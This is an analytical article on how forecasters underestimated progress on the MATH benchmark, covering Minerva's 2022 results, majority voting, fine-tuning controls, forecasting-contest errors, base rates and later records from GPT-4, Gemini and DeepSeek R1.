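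Lewkowycz and colleagues also looked at which mistakes the larger model avoided. They took 216 problems on which the 8B and 62B models' top answers each had at least 15% of the votes, but only one model was right. The 62B model was right on 201 of these and the 8B model on 15, so the larger model had lost very little of what the smaller one could do.

In those 201 problems, the 8B model's most common failures were incorrect reasoning (82 cases) and incorrect calculation (70). It misunderstood the question in 22 cases and relied on a false fact in 16. Most of the benefit of size therefore came from more reliable reasoning and calculation. On GSM8K, a larger PaLM model had likewise avoided many of the mistakes a smaller one made.

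Voting could make up for a smaller model, but it took much more computation. Minerva 62B scored 43.4% by voting over 256 solutions, while Minerva 540B scored 33.6% with one answer. Writing 256 solutions with the 62B model takes about 30 times as much computation as writing one of the same length with the 540B model. With 64 solutions, the 62B model would still have scored about 42%, using about seven times as much computation as the 540B model.

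### Testing the 2021 trend line

The scores from 2021 implied that every tenfold increase in parameters would add 1.28 points. Extending that trend from the 1.5B GPT-2 gives a predicted score for each PaLM model.

| Size | GPT-2 trend line | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 7.9% | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62B | 9.0% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540B | 10.2% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

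At 540B parameters, the trend line's prediction was only 1.4 points too high for PaLM, a general model, even though this meant extending the trend to a model 360 times larger than the biggest GPT-2. Minerva had the same number of parameters as PaLM but scored more than three times the prediction with one answer, and about five times with voting. The trend failed once Google changed the training text and the way of choosing answers.

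The close match at 540B was partly luck, because the two smaller PaLM models scored far below the line. PaLM gained about 4 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, three times the rate of the GPT-2 models, but it started from a much lower score. A somewhat larger PaLM would probably have scored above the line.

The comparison is also rough because the two sets of tests differed. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models on practice problems and fine-tuned them on MATH, while PaLM had only four solved examples in its prompt. That put PaLM at a disadvantage, especially at the smaller sizes. But PaLM wrote out its steps, which probably helped the largest model, and a more lenient program graded its answers. That program raised Minerva's score by about one point and probably raised PaLM's by less, because PaLM had fewer right answers for it to recognise.

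PaLM's scores also give a new estimate of how large a general model would need to be to reach 40%. Between 62B and 540B parameters, PaLM gained 4.7 points per tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 2 × 10¹⁸ parameters. If the log-odds of a correct answer rise steadily instead, it would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁴, or 280 times the size of PaLM 540B. Both estimates are far below 10³⁵, but far above the size of any model that existed in 2022.

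### The fine-tuning control

Minerva might have beaten PaLM only because it was more familiar with how MATH problems and their solutions are written. Fine-tuning on the benchmark's 7,500 training problems teaches this directly. When Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8B versions of both models this way, PaLM's score rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, while Minerva's did not improve.

Fine-tuning raised PaLM's score by 4.1 points, about a third of the 12.6 points that mathematical training added at this size. In log-odds, the gain is 1.36 out of 2.38, or a little over half. Some of Minerva's lead over PaLM may therefore have come from learning the format and typical methods of such problems. That can't explain the rest of the lead, because the fine-tuned PaLM had thousands of examples of both and still solved fewer than half as many problems as Minerva.

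The result for Minerva suggests that the 8B model had already learned from its earlier training whatever it could have learned from those 7,500 problems. Google therefore lost little by not fine-tuning, at least at this size. Google did not report the same control for the 62B and 540B models.

The control, PaLM 8B fine-tuned on MATH, scored 5.6%, which is close to results from 2021. Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned two other models on MATH that year, also without extra mathematical pretraining. The 1.5B GPT-2 scored 5.5%, and a 13B GPT-3 scored 5.2% or 5.6% (their paper gives both figures). The largest of the three models is almost nine times the size of the smallest, and they come from different families and years, yet they all scored about the same. More parameters seem to have made almost no difference when models had only the 7,500 problems to learn competition mathematics from.

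### How much voting got out of the model

Voting among 64 solutions gave Minerva 97% of the accuracy it reached with a large number of them. For the 62B model, which scored 43.4% with the larger vote, that is about 42.1%. This is 14.5 points above its score with one answer, or about 92% of the full 15.8-point gain. The 540B model scored 50.3% using only 64 solutions. If the 97% figure held for it too, a larger vote would have raised its score to about 52%.

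Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried choosing the solution the model gave the highest probability. This scored 23.8% on MATH, against 42.0% for voting. The voting score suggests that they used the 62B model. If so, choosing by probability did worse than taking a single answer, which scored 27.6% with that model.

One possible explanation is length. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with every token the model writes. A careful solution of 100 tokens with an average probability of 95% each has a probability of about 0.6%, so it would rank below a careless one of 20 tokens at 85% each, which has a probability of about 3.9%. But length isn't the whole problem, because "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models", which proposed majority voting, adjusted for length when it weighted PaLM's votes by probability,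 and the weighting still didn't help.

Pass@256 is a more lenient measure that counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 solutions has the right final answer. Minerva 62B scored 84.5% by this measure, nearly twice its score with voting. On about 2,055 problems, it reached the right answer at least once, but voting selected a wrong answer.

Many of those right answers were lucky. A model with a 1% chance of guessing the right answer on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that about 30% of the right answers that appeared only once in 256 solutions were false positives. Allowing for such cases, they estimated that the true pass@256 was over 68%.

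A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Voting solved 43.4% of the problems, and pass@256 adds 41.1 points. If 30% of the added answers are false positives, the rest contribute 28.8 points, for a total of 72.2%. The true figure may be higher, because luck is most likely on problems with only one right answer in 256. But the calculation also counts every answer that won the vote as sound. Removing 8% of them, the share of false positives among the 62B model's single answers, would lower the total to about 68.7%.

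Pass@256 requires someone who knows the answer to pick out the right solution, so the model could not have achieved that score by itself. The score shows how much a better way of choosing could have added. A perfect choice among 256 answers would have raised the 62B model's score from 27.6% with a single answer to about 68%, and voting provided roughly two fifths of that rise.

### What the scores can't separate

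Lewkowycz and colleagues had both PaLM and Minerva write out their steps on MATH and reported no scores for direct answers, so PaLM's 8.8% already includes any benefit from chain-of-thought. Dyer and Gur-Ari list written steps among the techniques behind Minerva's results but don't estimate how much the steps contributed.

Results from other tests are a poor guide to how much written steps helped on MATH. On GSM8K, written steps raised PaLM 540B's score from 17.9% to 56.9%, a gain of 1.80 in log-odds. If they had helped as much on MATH, PaLM would have scored only about 1.6% by answering directly. That is hard to believe, since the 175B GPT-3 scored 5.2% on direct answers with a similar kind of prompt. Written steps probably helped PaLM less on MATH than on GSM8K.

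Writing out steps may have helped Minerva much more, because steps help only when they are reliable, and mathematical training made them more reliable. Some of the 24.8 points credited to training may therefore depend on the written steps, and the same training might have added much less if Minerva had been limited to direct answers.

The gain from training also combines the effects of several changes. Minerva was trained on more text than PaLM, the text was about mathematics and science, and its formulas were intact. Davidson and colleagues list the whole gain under "data cleaning", but the Minerva group reported no model trained on the same web pages after ordinary cleaning. They also did not test the web pages and the scientific papers separately. Their scores therefore measure the overall effect of the new text, but not how much the preserved formulas contributed.

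How much of the gain is credited to training and how much to voting depends on which is added first. The paper gives no MATH score for PaLM with voting, so the split at the start of this section has to put training first. On GSM8K, scores are available for the 540B versions of PaLM and Minerva both with and without voting, so both orders can be compared.

| GSM8K, 540B models | One answer | Vote over 40 |
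|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| Minerva | 58.8% | 78.5% |

Training adds 2.3 points and voting 19.7 if training is counted first, or 4.1 and 17.9 if voting is counted first. Neither order is more correct, and the choice shifts the split by only 1.8 points here because training contributed so little.

PaLM's MATH score with voting is missing, so it has to be estimated. It would be about 16% if voting doubled PaLM's odds of a correct answer, as it did Minerva's, and about 18% if voting raised those odds as much as it did for PaLM on GSM8K. Voting would then account for 7 to 9 points of the gain and training for the remaining 32 to 34, rather than the 16.7 and 24.8 points found by counting training first. In log-odds the order matters much less, and training accounts for roughly two thirds of the gain or more either way.

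The benefit of mathematical training also depends heavily on the test. At 540B parameters, the training added 24.8 points on MATH but only 2.3 on GSM8K, a difference small enough to be chance. GSM8K problems use everyday language and basic arithmetic, which PaLM had probably already learned from general text. MATH problems use LaTeX formulas and methods that are rare outside mathematical writing, so PaLM had much more to learn from the new text.

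### What other models could already do

The record of 6.9% also understated what AI systems could do by mid-2022. OpenAI's publicly available davinci-002 scored 19.1% in tests by Lewkowycz and colleagues. It was not trained on Google's mathematical text collection, though its training data may have included a good deal of mathematics and code.

Davinci-002, a model that others could already use, could therefore have achieved 12.2 of the 43.4 points by which Minerva raised the record. In log-odds, this was 1.16 of 2.61, or 44% of the rise. Majority voting was also public. If it had doubled davinci-002's odds as it doubled Minerva's, davinci-002 would have scored about 32% without any new training.

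Part of the jump on 30 June 2022 thus occurred because nobody had tested a better model on the full benchmark and reported the result in the fifteen months after the MATH paper. Minerva's lead shrinks to 31.2 points when measured from davinci-002's score, or to about 18 if both models use voting.

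## July 2022: how far off the forecasts were, and why

On 30 June 2022 the record score on MATH was 50.3%, almost four times the crowd's median forecast of 12.7%. The MATH and MMLU records were both above the crowd's 90% credible intervals, while the results for the image and video benchmarks were within them.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds | Inside the 90% interval |
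|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 | no |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 | no |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 | yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 | yes |

In log-odds, the error on MATH was more than four times the error on MMLU and about eleven times the error on adversarial CIFAR-10. Adversarial CIFAR-10, the robustness test, was the only benchmark where progress was slower than forecast. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI systems were becoming capable faster than they were becoming safe.

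The record score on MATH rose by 2.61 in log-odds in ten and a half months. The crowd had expected a rise of 2.68 over nearly four years, to 52% in June 2025. If the crowd's forecast rises steadily in log-odds between its medians for 2024 and 2025, it reaches Minerva's score of 50.3% at the start of June 2025, almost three years after Minerva did. On MMLU, the crowd expected the record to rise by 0.29 in log-odds, and it rose by 0.74.

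### What one day changed

Minerva came out on 30 June, the last day that counted for the forecasts. Steinhardt wrote that he had been told this was a coincidence. If Google had released it a day later, the MATH result would have been the previous record.

Under the rules quoted in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, a score from any published paper or official company announcement counted, as long as the developers had not trained the model on the test problems. Steinhardt would decide ambiguous cases. His history of the record has only two entries, 6.9% in March 2021 and 50.3% on 30 June 2022, and Lewkowycz and colleagues also list 6.9% as the best earlier result. PaLM's 8.8% and davinci-002's 19.1% first appeared in the Minerva paper, so they would also have been a day late.

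The only serious rival to Minerva's score was the 81.1% that Drori and colleagues had reported on 90 MATH problems, using programs written by Codex. Davis (2022), in *Limits of an AI program for solving college math problems*, objected that the problems are solved by SymPy, an algebra library that experts spent years developing, and not by the neural network. This objection matters only if the contest banned calculators, but a score on 90 selected problems couldn't have counted even if they were allowed.

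The same paper also reports a lower but more informative result for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which solved 23 of the 90 problems (25.5%) without using code or seeing examples in its prompt. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is between about 18% and 35%, and the sample left out geometry, so this wasn't a qualifying score either. But the paper's revision is dated 1 June 2022, so four weeks before the deadline there was already published evidence that an ordinary language model could do much better than 6.9%, and probably better than 12.7%.

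Without Minerva, the record on 30 June would almost certainly have been 6.9%, and the crowd's median forecast would have been 5.8 points too high. A record can't fall, so 6.9% was the lowest possible result. For forecasters who gave less than a 5% chance to no progress, the result would have fallen below their intervals instead of above them.

The timing excuses very little of the forecasting error. If Google had published Minerva one day later, on 1 July 2022, the forecast for 2022 would have been too high instead of too low, but Minerva would still have passed the crowd's median for June 2023 (21%) a year early and the one for June 2024 (31%) two years early.

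The forecast for MMLU, one of the contest's two language benchmarks, had already proved too low six months before the deadline. Gopher, a 280B model from the AI company DeepMind, scored 60.0% in December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, compared this score with the contest's forecast of 57.1% and pointed out that it exceeded the forecasters' expectations. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, scored 67.5% in March 2022, which was still the record at the end of June.

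A single paper could decide the MATH question, so a good forecast would have treated the result as likely to be either close to 6.9% or a good deal higher. In July 2022 Steinhardt estimated that papers making a serious attempt on mathematics appear about 1.1 times a year. At that rate, the chance of none in ten and a half months is about 38%. A forecaster who reasoned like this in 2021 would have put 38% on a record near 6.9% and spread the other 62% over higher scores. The forecaster's median would have been 12.7% if 12 of those 62 points lay below 12.7% and the other 50 lay anywhere above it.

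A forecaster could therefore have given a median of 12.7% and still expected any serious attempt to score 30% or more. The crowd erred in giving such scores hardly any probability. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reported in a 2023 review of the contest that the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely.

### Prizes, the interface and skill

The average participant could expect about $20 per question, which is poor pay for careful research. But lack of effort would probably have hurt the other forecasts too, and the same crowd, with the same prize money, came within 0.2 log-odds of the result on both vision benchmarks. The Samotsvety group, which earned far more, expected even slower progress on MATH. Better pay might have led participants to read more, but most of the material available in 2021 gave reasons for pessimism.

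Hypermind's limit on the width of forecasts explains the error on MMLU better than the error on MATH. Lifland had complained about the limit in his MMLU notes, and he thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% interval if he could have chosen any shape for his forecast. He hadn't reached the limit on MATH. He would have given more weight to high MATH scores if he could have combined several curves into one forecast, but he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

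Simply widening the forecast would also have worked poorly. Suppose a forecaster keeps the median at 12.7% and widens a bell curve in log-odds until its 95th percentile reaches 50.3%. The 5th percentile drops to about 2%, and 28% of the probability ends up below 6.9%, a level the record could not fall below. A sound forecast needed a lopsided shape, with a short lower side and a long upper one. The combined curves Lifland wanted would have allowed this shape.

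Hypermind's traders may have been less well informed than forecasters elsewhere, as a participant who commented on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* thought, but the hand-picked Samotsvety group was further off. It had put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. Since a record can't fall, Minerva's score ruled out about three quarters of that distribution years before 2026. If the Samotsvety group was more skilled, a lack of general forecasting skill can't be the main cause of the errors.

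### The low record, the size trend and new methods

The participant who doubted the traders' knowledge also guessed that seeing the current record on Hypermind's page had lowered uninformed forecasters' estimates. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. The 6.9% record was a poor anchor because it came from a single paper and a 1.5B model. Barnett made a similar point after Minerva came out, writing that such a low record was unsurprising when nobody had fine-tuned anything larger than GPT-2. Hendrycks and colleagues had in fact also fine-tuned a 13B GPT-3, which did no better, but nobody had published a score for a large model with extra mathematical training.

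Anchoring can't fully explain the error, because the crowd also missed on MMLU. Several models, including the 175B GPT-3, already had MMLU scores by August 2021, and those scores were a much fairer measure of what AI could do. The forecasts for language models must have had a more general problem.

OpenAI's davinci-002 helps to separate the general error from the part specific to MATH. It had none of the mathematical training Google gave Minerva, and it scored 19.1%, which was 0.48 log-odds above the crowd's median for MATH. Chinchilla, also a general model, beat the median for MMLU by 0.44. General progress in language models therefore exceeded the crowd's expectations by about the same amount on both benchmarks. The closeness of the two figures may be partly luck, and davinci-002's training data could have included a lot of mathematics. Still, the comparison suggests that about a quarter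 of the error on MATH came from underestimating language models in general, with the other 1.46 log-odds being the gap between davinci-002 and Minerva.

Forecasters may also have erred by relying on the 2021 scores, which rose little with model size. Planned Obsolescence quotes the Berkeley group's warning about that trend. But the crowd's medians were far above the trend, which later held up fairly well for PaLM. More evidence for a flat trend appeared after the contest closed. *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher beat smaller models on 55 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and names abstract algebra and high-school mathematics as notable exceptions, where greater size seemed to hurt.

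Forecasters who believed in 2021 that size alone would do little for mathematics were thus right, but they misjudged the effect of everything else. Majority voting alone would have raised PaLM's score to an estimated 16% to 18%, only a little above the crowd's median for June 2022, while mathematical training alone raised it to 33.6%, which is 1.25 log-odds above the median.

Mathematical training was therefore the decisive step. It was also the step forecasters had the best chance of foreseeing, because the Berkeley group had already raised GPT-2's score with practice problems. A forecaster could have asked what would happen if a large company did something similar with its largest model, but would still have had to guess that a company would try this, that it would finish by June, and that ordinary mathematical web pages would work as well as practice problems. The only published experiment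 had given no reason to expect the last of these.

Majority voting was harder to foresee, since its paper came out six months after the contest closed. Forecasters in September 2021 couldn't have given a probability to that specific method, but their medians suggest that they left room for methods that didn't exist yet. They seem to have expected these methods to bring a steady stream of small improvements.

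### Whether researchers would have done better

In his review of the first year's results, Steinhardt argued that the median machine-learning researcher would have been even further off than the crowd. He thought he expected somewhat faster progress than most researchers did, and some of his students thought he expected much faster progress than most. If so, the typical researcher would have forecast a lower score than Steinhardt, whose forecast was already lower than the crowd's.

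The weak point is that no researcher had registered a forecast that could be checked, as Steinhardt himself said. He had published his surprise but no number of his own. Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other machine-learning researchers and found none.

One forecast from inside the field surfaced in July 2025, when Alexander Wei, who had been Steinhardt's doctoral student in 2021 and later worked at OpenAI, recalled that Steinhardt had asked him to forecast progress in mathematics. In a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, Wei said he had predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025 and had thought everyone else was too optimistic. In log-odds, he predicted a gain of 1.75 in four years, compared with the crowd's 2.68 and the actual gain of 2.61 by June 2022. This fits Steinhardt's argument well, but it is one person's memory four years later, in an announcement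 that the story made more impressive. As Steinhardt's student, Wei was also hardly an independent sample of the field.

AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts in 2016 and again in mid-2022 when AI would reach various milestones. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 2016 answers were reasonably well calibrated overall, though progress in language and programming was faster than expected. The experts surveyed in 2022 thought it would take years for AI to write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but models did both within months. Researchers evidently could underestimate language models badly, which makes Steinhardt's claim plausible. None of the survey questions concerned a benchmark score, though, so the answers can't show that researchers would have done worse than the crowd on MATH.

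In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt questioned his earlier low opinion of experts' forecasts, which had come from informal hallway conversations. When AI experts made formal forecasts in a later tournament, they did better than generalists. He suggested that experts who volunteer for a tournament may be better forecasters than most of their colleagues, and that people think harder about a number they have to submit. The second reason also applies to 2021, since a researcher who called MATH hopeless in conversation might have given a much wider range after working on a forecast for an hour.

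The group at Google had Minerva's scores before it published them, so some researchers must have known more than any forecaster. That kind of knowledge rarely reaches a forecasting contest. In the following year's contest, one participant withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

### How often new benchmarks jump

One commenter on Steinhardt's review argued that forecasters should have looked at base rates, or how often similar things had happened before. The commenter pointed to LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. The best score on it rose from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year, a log-odds gain of 2.50, which is very close to the gain on MATH. The commenter thought that with such a low score and so few attempts, even a result of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance, but admitted having the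 benefit of hindsight.

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* supports the general pattern with a chart of progress on older benchmarks, concluding that huge early gains are common, followed by slower ones. On another benchmark, the record went from 67% to 86% within two months, then took four more months to pass 90%. But both sources rely on a handful of well-known benchmarks, and people tend to remember the ones where progress was fast.

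Erdil and Sevilla (2023) gathered a much larger collection for *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. (Speedrunning is the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, and they first developed their method on its world records.) The collection contains 1,552 improvements to the records on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, up to November 2021, so most of the data existed when the contest closed.

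Their model predicts the size of each improvement from its place in the sequence. If g is the gain in log-odds from the t-th improvement on a benchmark, then

ln g = α + β ln t + ε,

where α differs between benchmarks, β measures how quickly gains shrink, and ε is random variation. The fitted averages are −1.545 for α and −0.573 for β. Applied to MATH, where Minerva was the first improvement after the original paper, the model gives the following:

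1. With t = 1, the term ln t is zero, so the median first improvement is e^(−1.545) = 0.21 log-odds. That would have taken MATH from 6.9% to 8.4%.
2. The variance of ε is 1.16 and the variance of α is 0.20. Together they give ln g a standard deviation of √1.36 = 1.17, so gains more than three times the median are quite common.
3. The actual gain of 2.61 is about 12 times the median. Its logarithm is 2.51 above the average, or 2.15 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1.6%.

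On this evidence, a first improvement as large as the one on MATH should happen about once in 60 benchmarks. Erdil and Sevilla similarly estimate, from their data as a whole, that improvements ten times larger than the recent norm occur at most about once in fifty. LAMBADA is also less persuasive, because a rate of 1.6% would produce about seven such jumps among 435 benchmarks, and finding one by searching for it shows little about how common they are.

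The calculation may understate the chance for two reasons. Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model only to benchmarks with at least four record scores, which excludes any benchmark nearly solved in one or two big jumps. The model also covers single improvements, while the contest covered a period that could have contained several. With three improvements by June 2022, the chance of a total gain of 2.61 would rise to about 4%, though there might also have been no improvements in that period.

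Using base rates would therefore not have made the forecast accurate. Someone who used this model to forecast a single improvement would have put the 95th percentile at 24%, and Minerva's score would still have been far outside a 90% interval. Under the model, the chance of the commenter's 80% was well under 1%. Even the crowd's median of 12.7% was high by this standard, since only about one first improvement in six is that large.

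Base rates would have given a better estimate of the chance of a very high score. The same model puts the 99th percentile at 65%, because it assumes that gains follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so the probability of large gains falls off slowly. If the crowd's forecast was instead a bell curve in log-odds with a 5% chance of a score above 20%, it gave a score of 50.3% or higher a chance of about one in 500 million. The result fell outside both forecasts' 90% intervals. The base-rate model gave it a chance of one in 60, so a forecaster using that model would only have been unlucky, but a forecaster who put the chance at one in 500 million would have misunderstood the situation.

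### What two misses show about calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. One result outside a 90% interval is only weak evidence of poor calibration, but two out of four is more suspicious. If the four results are independent, a well-calibrated crowd would miss exactly two 4.9% of the time. An overconfident crowd whose 90% intervals contain the result only half the time would miss exactly two 37.5% of the time. That is 7.7 times as likely, so two misses are fairly strong evidence of overconfidence.

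But the results for MATH and MMLU weren't independent, because both depended on how fast language models improved. A crowd that misjudged that pace would miss on both. If the two count as a single question, the crowd missed one out of three. A calibrated crowd would do that 24% of the time and the overconfident one 37.5%, so the outcome is only 1.5 times as likely under overconfidence. The right ratio is somewhere between this one and the one for independent results, because the MATH result also had causes of its own.

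Judging calibration properly takes many more questions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, drew on 69 resolved questions about AI that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. With 90% intervals on that many independent questions, a calibrated crowd would miss about 7, and almost always between 2 and 12, while the overconfident crowd would miss about 35.

A count of misses leaves out how far the results were from the forecasts, which on MATH is more informative. The bell curve with a 5% chance of a score above 20% was much too narrow: a result of 50.3% is about 1.7 million times as likely under a curve with the same median and three times the spread. A single question is therefore enough to establish that a particular forecast was much too narrow, but not whether the same people's forecasts would be too narrow on other subjects. Their intervals for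 the two vision benchmarks, made in the same weeks, both contained the result.

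## July 2022 to 2026: later forecasts and what MATH scores became

Forecasters predicted the next MATH record much more accurately. Within weeks of Minerva's release, they put the record for 30 June 2023 between about 64% and 74%, and it turned out to be 69.6%. The crowd's median forecast in 2021 for the same date had been 21%. Forecasts for two or three years ahead were still too low, and by early 2025 the leading models scored so close to 100% that their MATH results barely differed.

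### Steinhardt's forecast for June 2023

Steinhardt published his own forecast and his reasons for it on 17 July 2022. The forecast came from a one-hour meeting in which his research group listed considerations, looked up facts, made first forecasts, then discussed and revised them.

In the most detailed part, Steinhardt listed ways to improve on Minerva and estimated the gain from each. The largest estimated gain was from a better method than majority voting for choosing among a model's solutions. Perfect selection would have added about 25 points to the 62B model's majority-voting score, and Steinhardt could easily imagine a gain of 8. More training on mathematical text might add about 5 points, since the 540B model hadn't finished one pass through the text collected for it. Better prompts for step-by-step reasoning might add 3 to 5 points, or possibly 10.

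He also expected about 4 points from a version of PaLM trained on more text for its size. DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had been trained that way, seemed to him about as good as a PaLM-style model four times as big. Making Minerva 8.7 times bigger had raised its score with voting by 7 points. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is 64% of an 8.7-fold one, and 64% of 7 points is 4.5. A model larger than PaLM might add another couple of points, but he wasn't sure that anyone would pay to train one.

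These ordinary-sized gains add up to between 22 and 24 points. Assuming Google or another large organisation made a serious attempt, Steinhardt forecast a median gain of 21 points, with a 25% chance of less than 14 and a 20% chance of more than 28.

He checked this figure against the trend. He calculated that the record had risen by 2.9 points a month, a little more than the actual 2.7, and that at that pace it would reach 85% by June 2023. Progress on older benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he guessed that the MATH record would now rise 60% as fast as before, which gave 71%. His guess was close. The record had risen by 33 points a year up to Minerva, and it rose by 19.3 points in the year after, or 59% as fast.

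Steinhardt also considered the possibility that nobody would make a serious attempt at MATH. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that had set records across many tasks, or 1.7 a year, which implied an 18% chance of none in the next twelve months. He put the chance of no major paper on mathematics at 33%. If the two were independent, the chance of neither such a model nor such a paper would be 6%. He raised it to 12% because a year without one would probably be more likely to lack the other, and because a new language model's developers might not test it on MATH.

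Putting these together gave a median of 71%. Steinhardt then looked at Metaculus, where the crowd's median was 74%, and moved his own forecast up:

| Percentile | First version | Published forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | | 55% |
| 12th | 55% | |
| 33rd | 63% | 66% |
| 50th | 71% | 73% |
| 80th | 80% | 84% |
| 90th | 89% | 90% |

The result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of the published forecast and about the 47th percentile of the first version, so copying the crowd made the forecast slightly worse.

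The record came from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI released on 31 May 2023, a month before the deadline. OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics and used majority voting. A single paper had again decided the outcome. The best other score without code from the first half of 2023 seems to have been 53.9%, also with GPT-4, which would have been below Steinhardt's 10th percentile. He wrote afterwards that even with hindsight it wasn't obvious that GPT-4 would come out in time and that somebody would also fine-tune it on mathematics.

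OpenAI measured the score on only 500 of the benchmark's 5,000 test problems because it had moved the rest into its training data. GPT-4 solved 348 of the 500, a result with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. That makes it about equally consistent with forecasts of 66% and 73%.

### Where the 19 points came from

In August 2023 Steinhardt went back to his list and estimated how much each change had contributed.

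| Source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022 | Estimate in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing answers better than by majority vote | 8 points, up to 25 | 0 |
| More mathematical text | about 5 | −1 |
| A base model trained on enough text for its size | about 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not listed | 2 |
| Better written steps | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
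| Total | 22 to 24 | 18 |

Steinhardt's second set of estimates adds up to the total gain he gave, 18 points (4 + 5 + 2 + 8 − 1). But the record rose from 50.3% to 69.6%, or 19.3 points, so his breakdown leaves 1.3 points unexplained.

Nearly every entry is a guess, which matters more than the gap. No experiment had separated these effects, and OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-4. The largest entry, 8 points for better written steps, refers to training that OpenAI did only to tidy up the format. OpenAI had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained the model on them so that it would put each step on a new line. Steinhardt's 8 points match a result on GSM8K, where similar training had raised a model's score from 74% to 82%, a gain of 0.47 in log-odds. The same log-odds gain ending at 69.6% is 10.7 points, which would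 more than fill the gap.

The forecast was right about the total but partly wrong about where the gains would come from. OpenAI developed a better way of choosing answers, the item with the most room for improvement, but the contest's rules excluded it from the official record. If it had counted, the record would have been just under 80%, near Steinhardt's 68th percentile. GPT-4 also had less mathematical fine-tuning than Minerva, 1.5 billion tokens against 26 billion. Errors in the other direction offset these shortfalls. Steinhardt had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text, and when he listed improvements to written steps, he was thinking of better prompts rather than further training.

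Steinhardt also wrote in 2023 that he had expected only some of his listed improvements to happen, but that most of them had. He was comparing the outcome with the 14-point gain he had called easy to imagine. His median forecast in 2022 was a 21-point gain, almost the sum of the whole list, so by that measure he had already expected most of the improvements.

### The crowds on Metaculus and Hypermind

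Two crowds forecast the same result, one on Metaculus and one in a second Hypermind round that closed on 14 August.

| Forecast for June 2023 | Median | Result minus median | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | 21% | +48.6 points | +2.15 |
| Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | +5.5 points | +0.25 |
| Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | −3.4 points | −0.17 |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | −4.4 points | −0.22 |

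All three 2022 medians were within six points of the result, but the forecasts weren't independent. Steinhardt had adjusted his towards Metaculus's, and Hypermind's participants had four weeks to read what he had published.

Steinhardt thought Hypermind's MATH forecast was better than his own, because it was narrower and still contained the result. But he ranked Hypermind last overall because of its MMLU forecast. GPT-4 raised the MMLU record to 86.4%, far outside the range of Hypermind's final forecast. Hypermind's median in July had been 72.5%, which Steinhardt had pointed out at the time looked too low, because Minerva was much better than the record holder, Chinchilla, at MMLU's science and mathematics questions. A model that combined the two would already have scored 74.2%.

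*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, repeats Steinhardt's ranking and reports that Hypermind's superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins. This is right for MMLU but misleading for MATH. Hypermind's forecasters also weren't necessarily superforecasters, who are generalists with very strong records, because anyone could enter its contest. Some of the contest's forecasts may have been out of date as well. One participant asked whether the 2023 figures included unrevised entries from 2021, and Steinhardt's review doesn't settle the question.

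Two benchmarks are too few to show that Metaculus is the better crowd. Open Philanthropy found that in an earlier tournament of AI questions, the Metaculus crowd only narrowly beat chance and did worse than on the site's numerical questions in general. Better information explains more of the improvement in the MATH forecasts than better forecasters do. By July 2022, forecasters had both a score from a serious attempt with a very large model and a detailed account of the model's mistakes.

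### The records of 2024 and 2025

In May 2024 Google reported 91.1% for a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialised in mathematics. The model wrote 256 solutions to each problem, and a trained scoring model chose among them. It didn't run code, so the score counts under any reading of the rule on calculators. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported 97.3% for its R1 model, so the record in June 2025 was at least that high.

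In July 2022, Steinhardt noted the Metaculus medians for these later dates, so they can be compared with the 2021 forecasts.

| 30 June of | Crowd in 2021 | Metaculus in July 2022 | Record | Error in 2021 (log-odds) | Error in July 2022 (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21% | 74% | 69.6% | +2.15 | −0.22 |
| 2024 | 31% | 83% | 91.1% | +3.13 | +0.74 |
| 2025 | 52% | 88% | at least 97.3% | at least +3.50 | at least +1.59 |

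The record score in 2024 was almost three times the crowd's 2021 median forecast for that year, and the 2025 record was almost twice the corresponding forecast. A model had reached 80% by May 2024, which Steinhardt had found hard to believe would happen by 2028.

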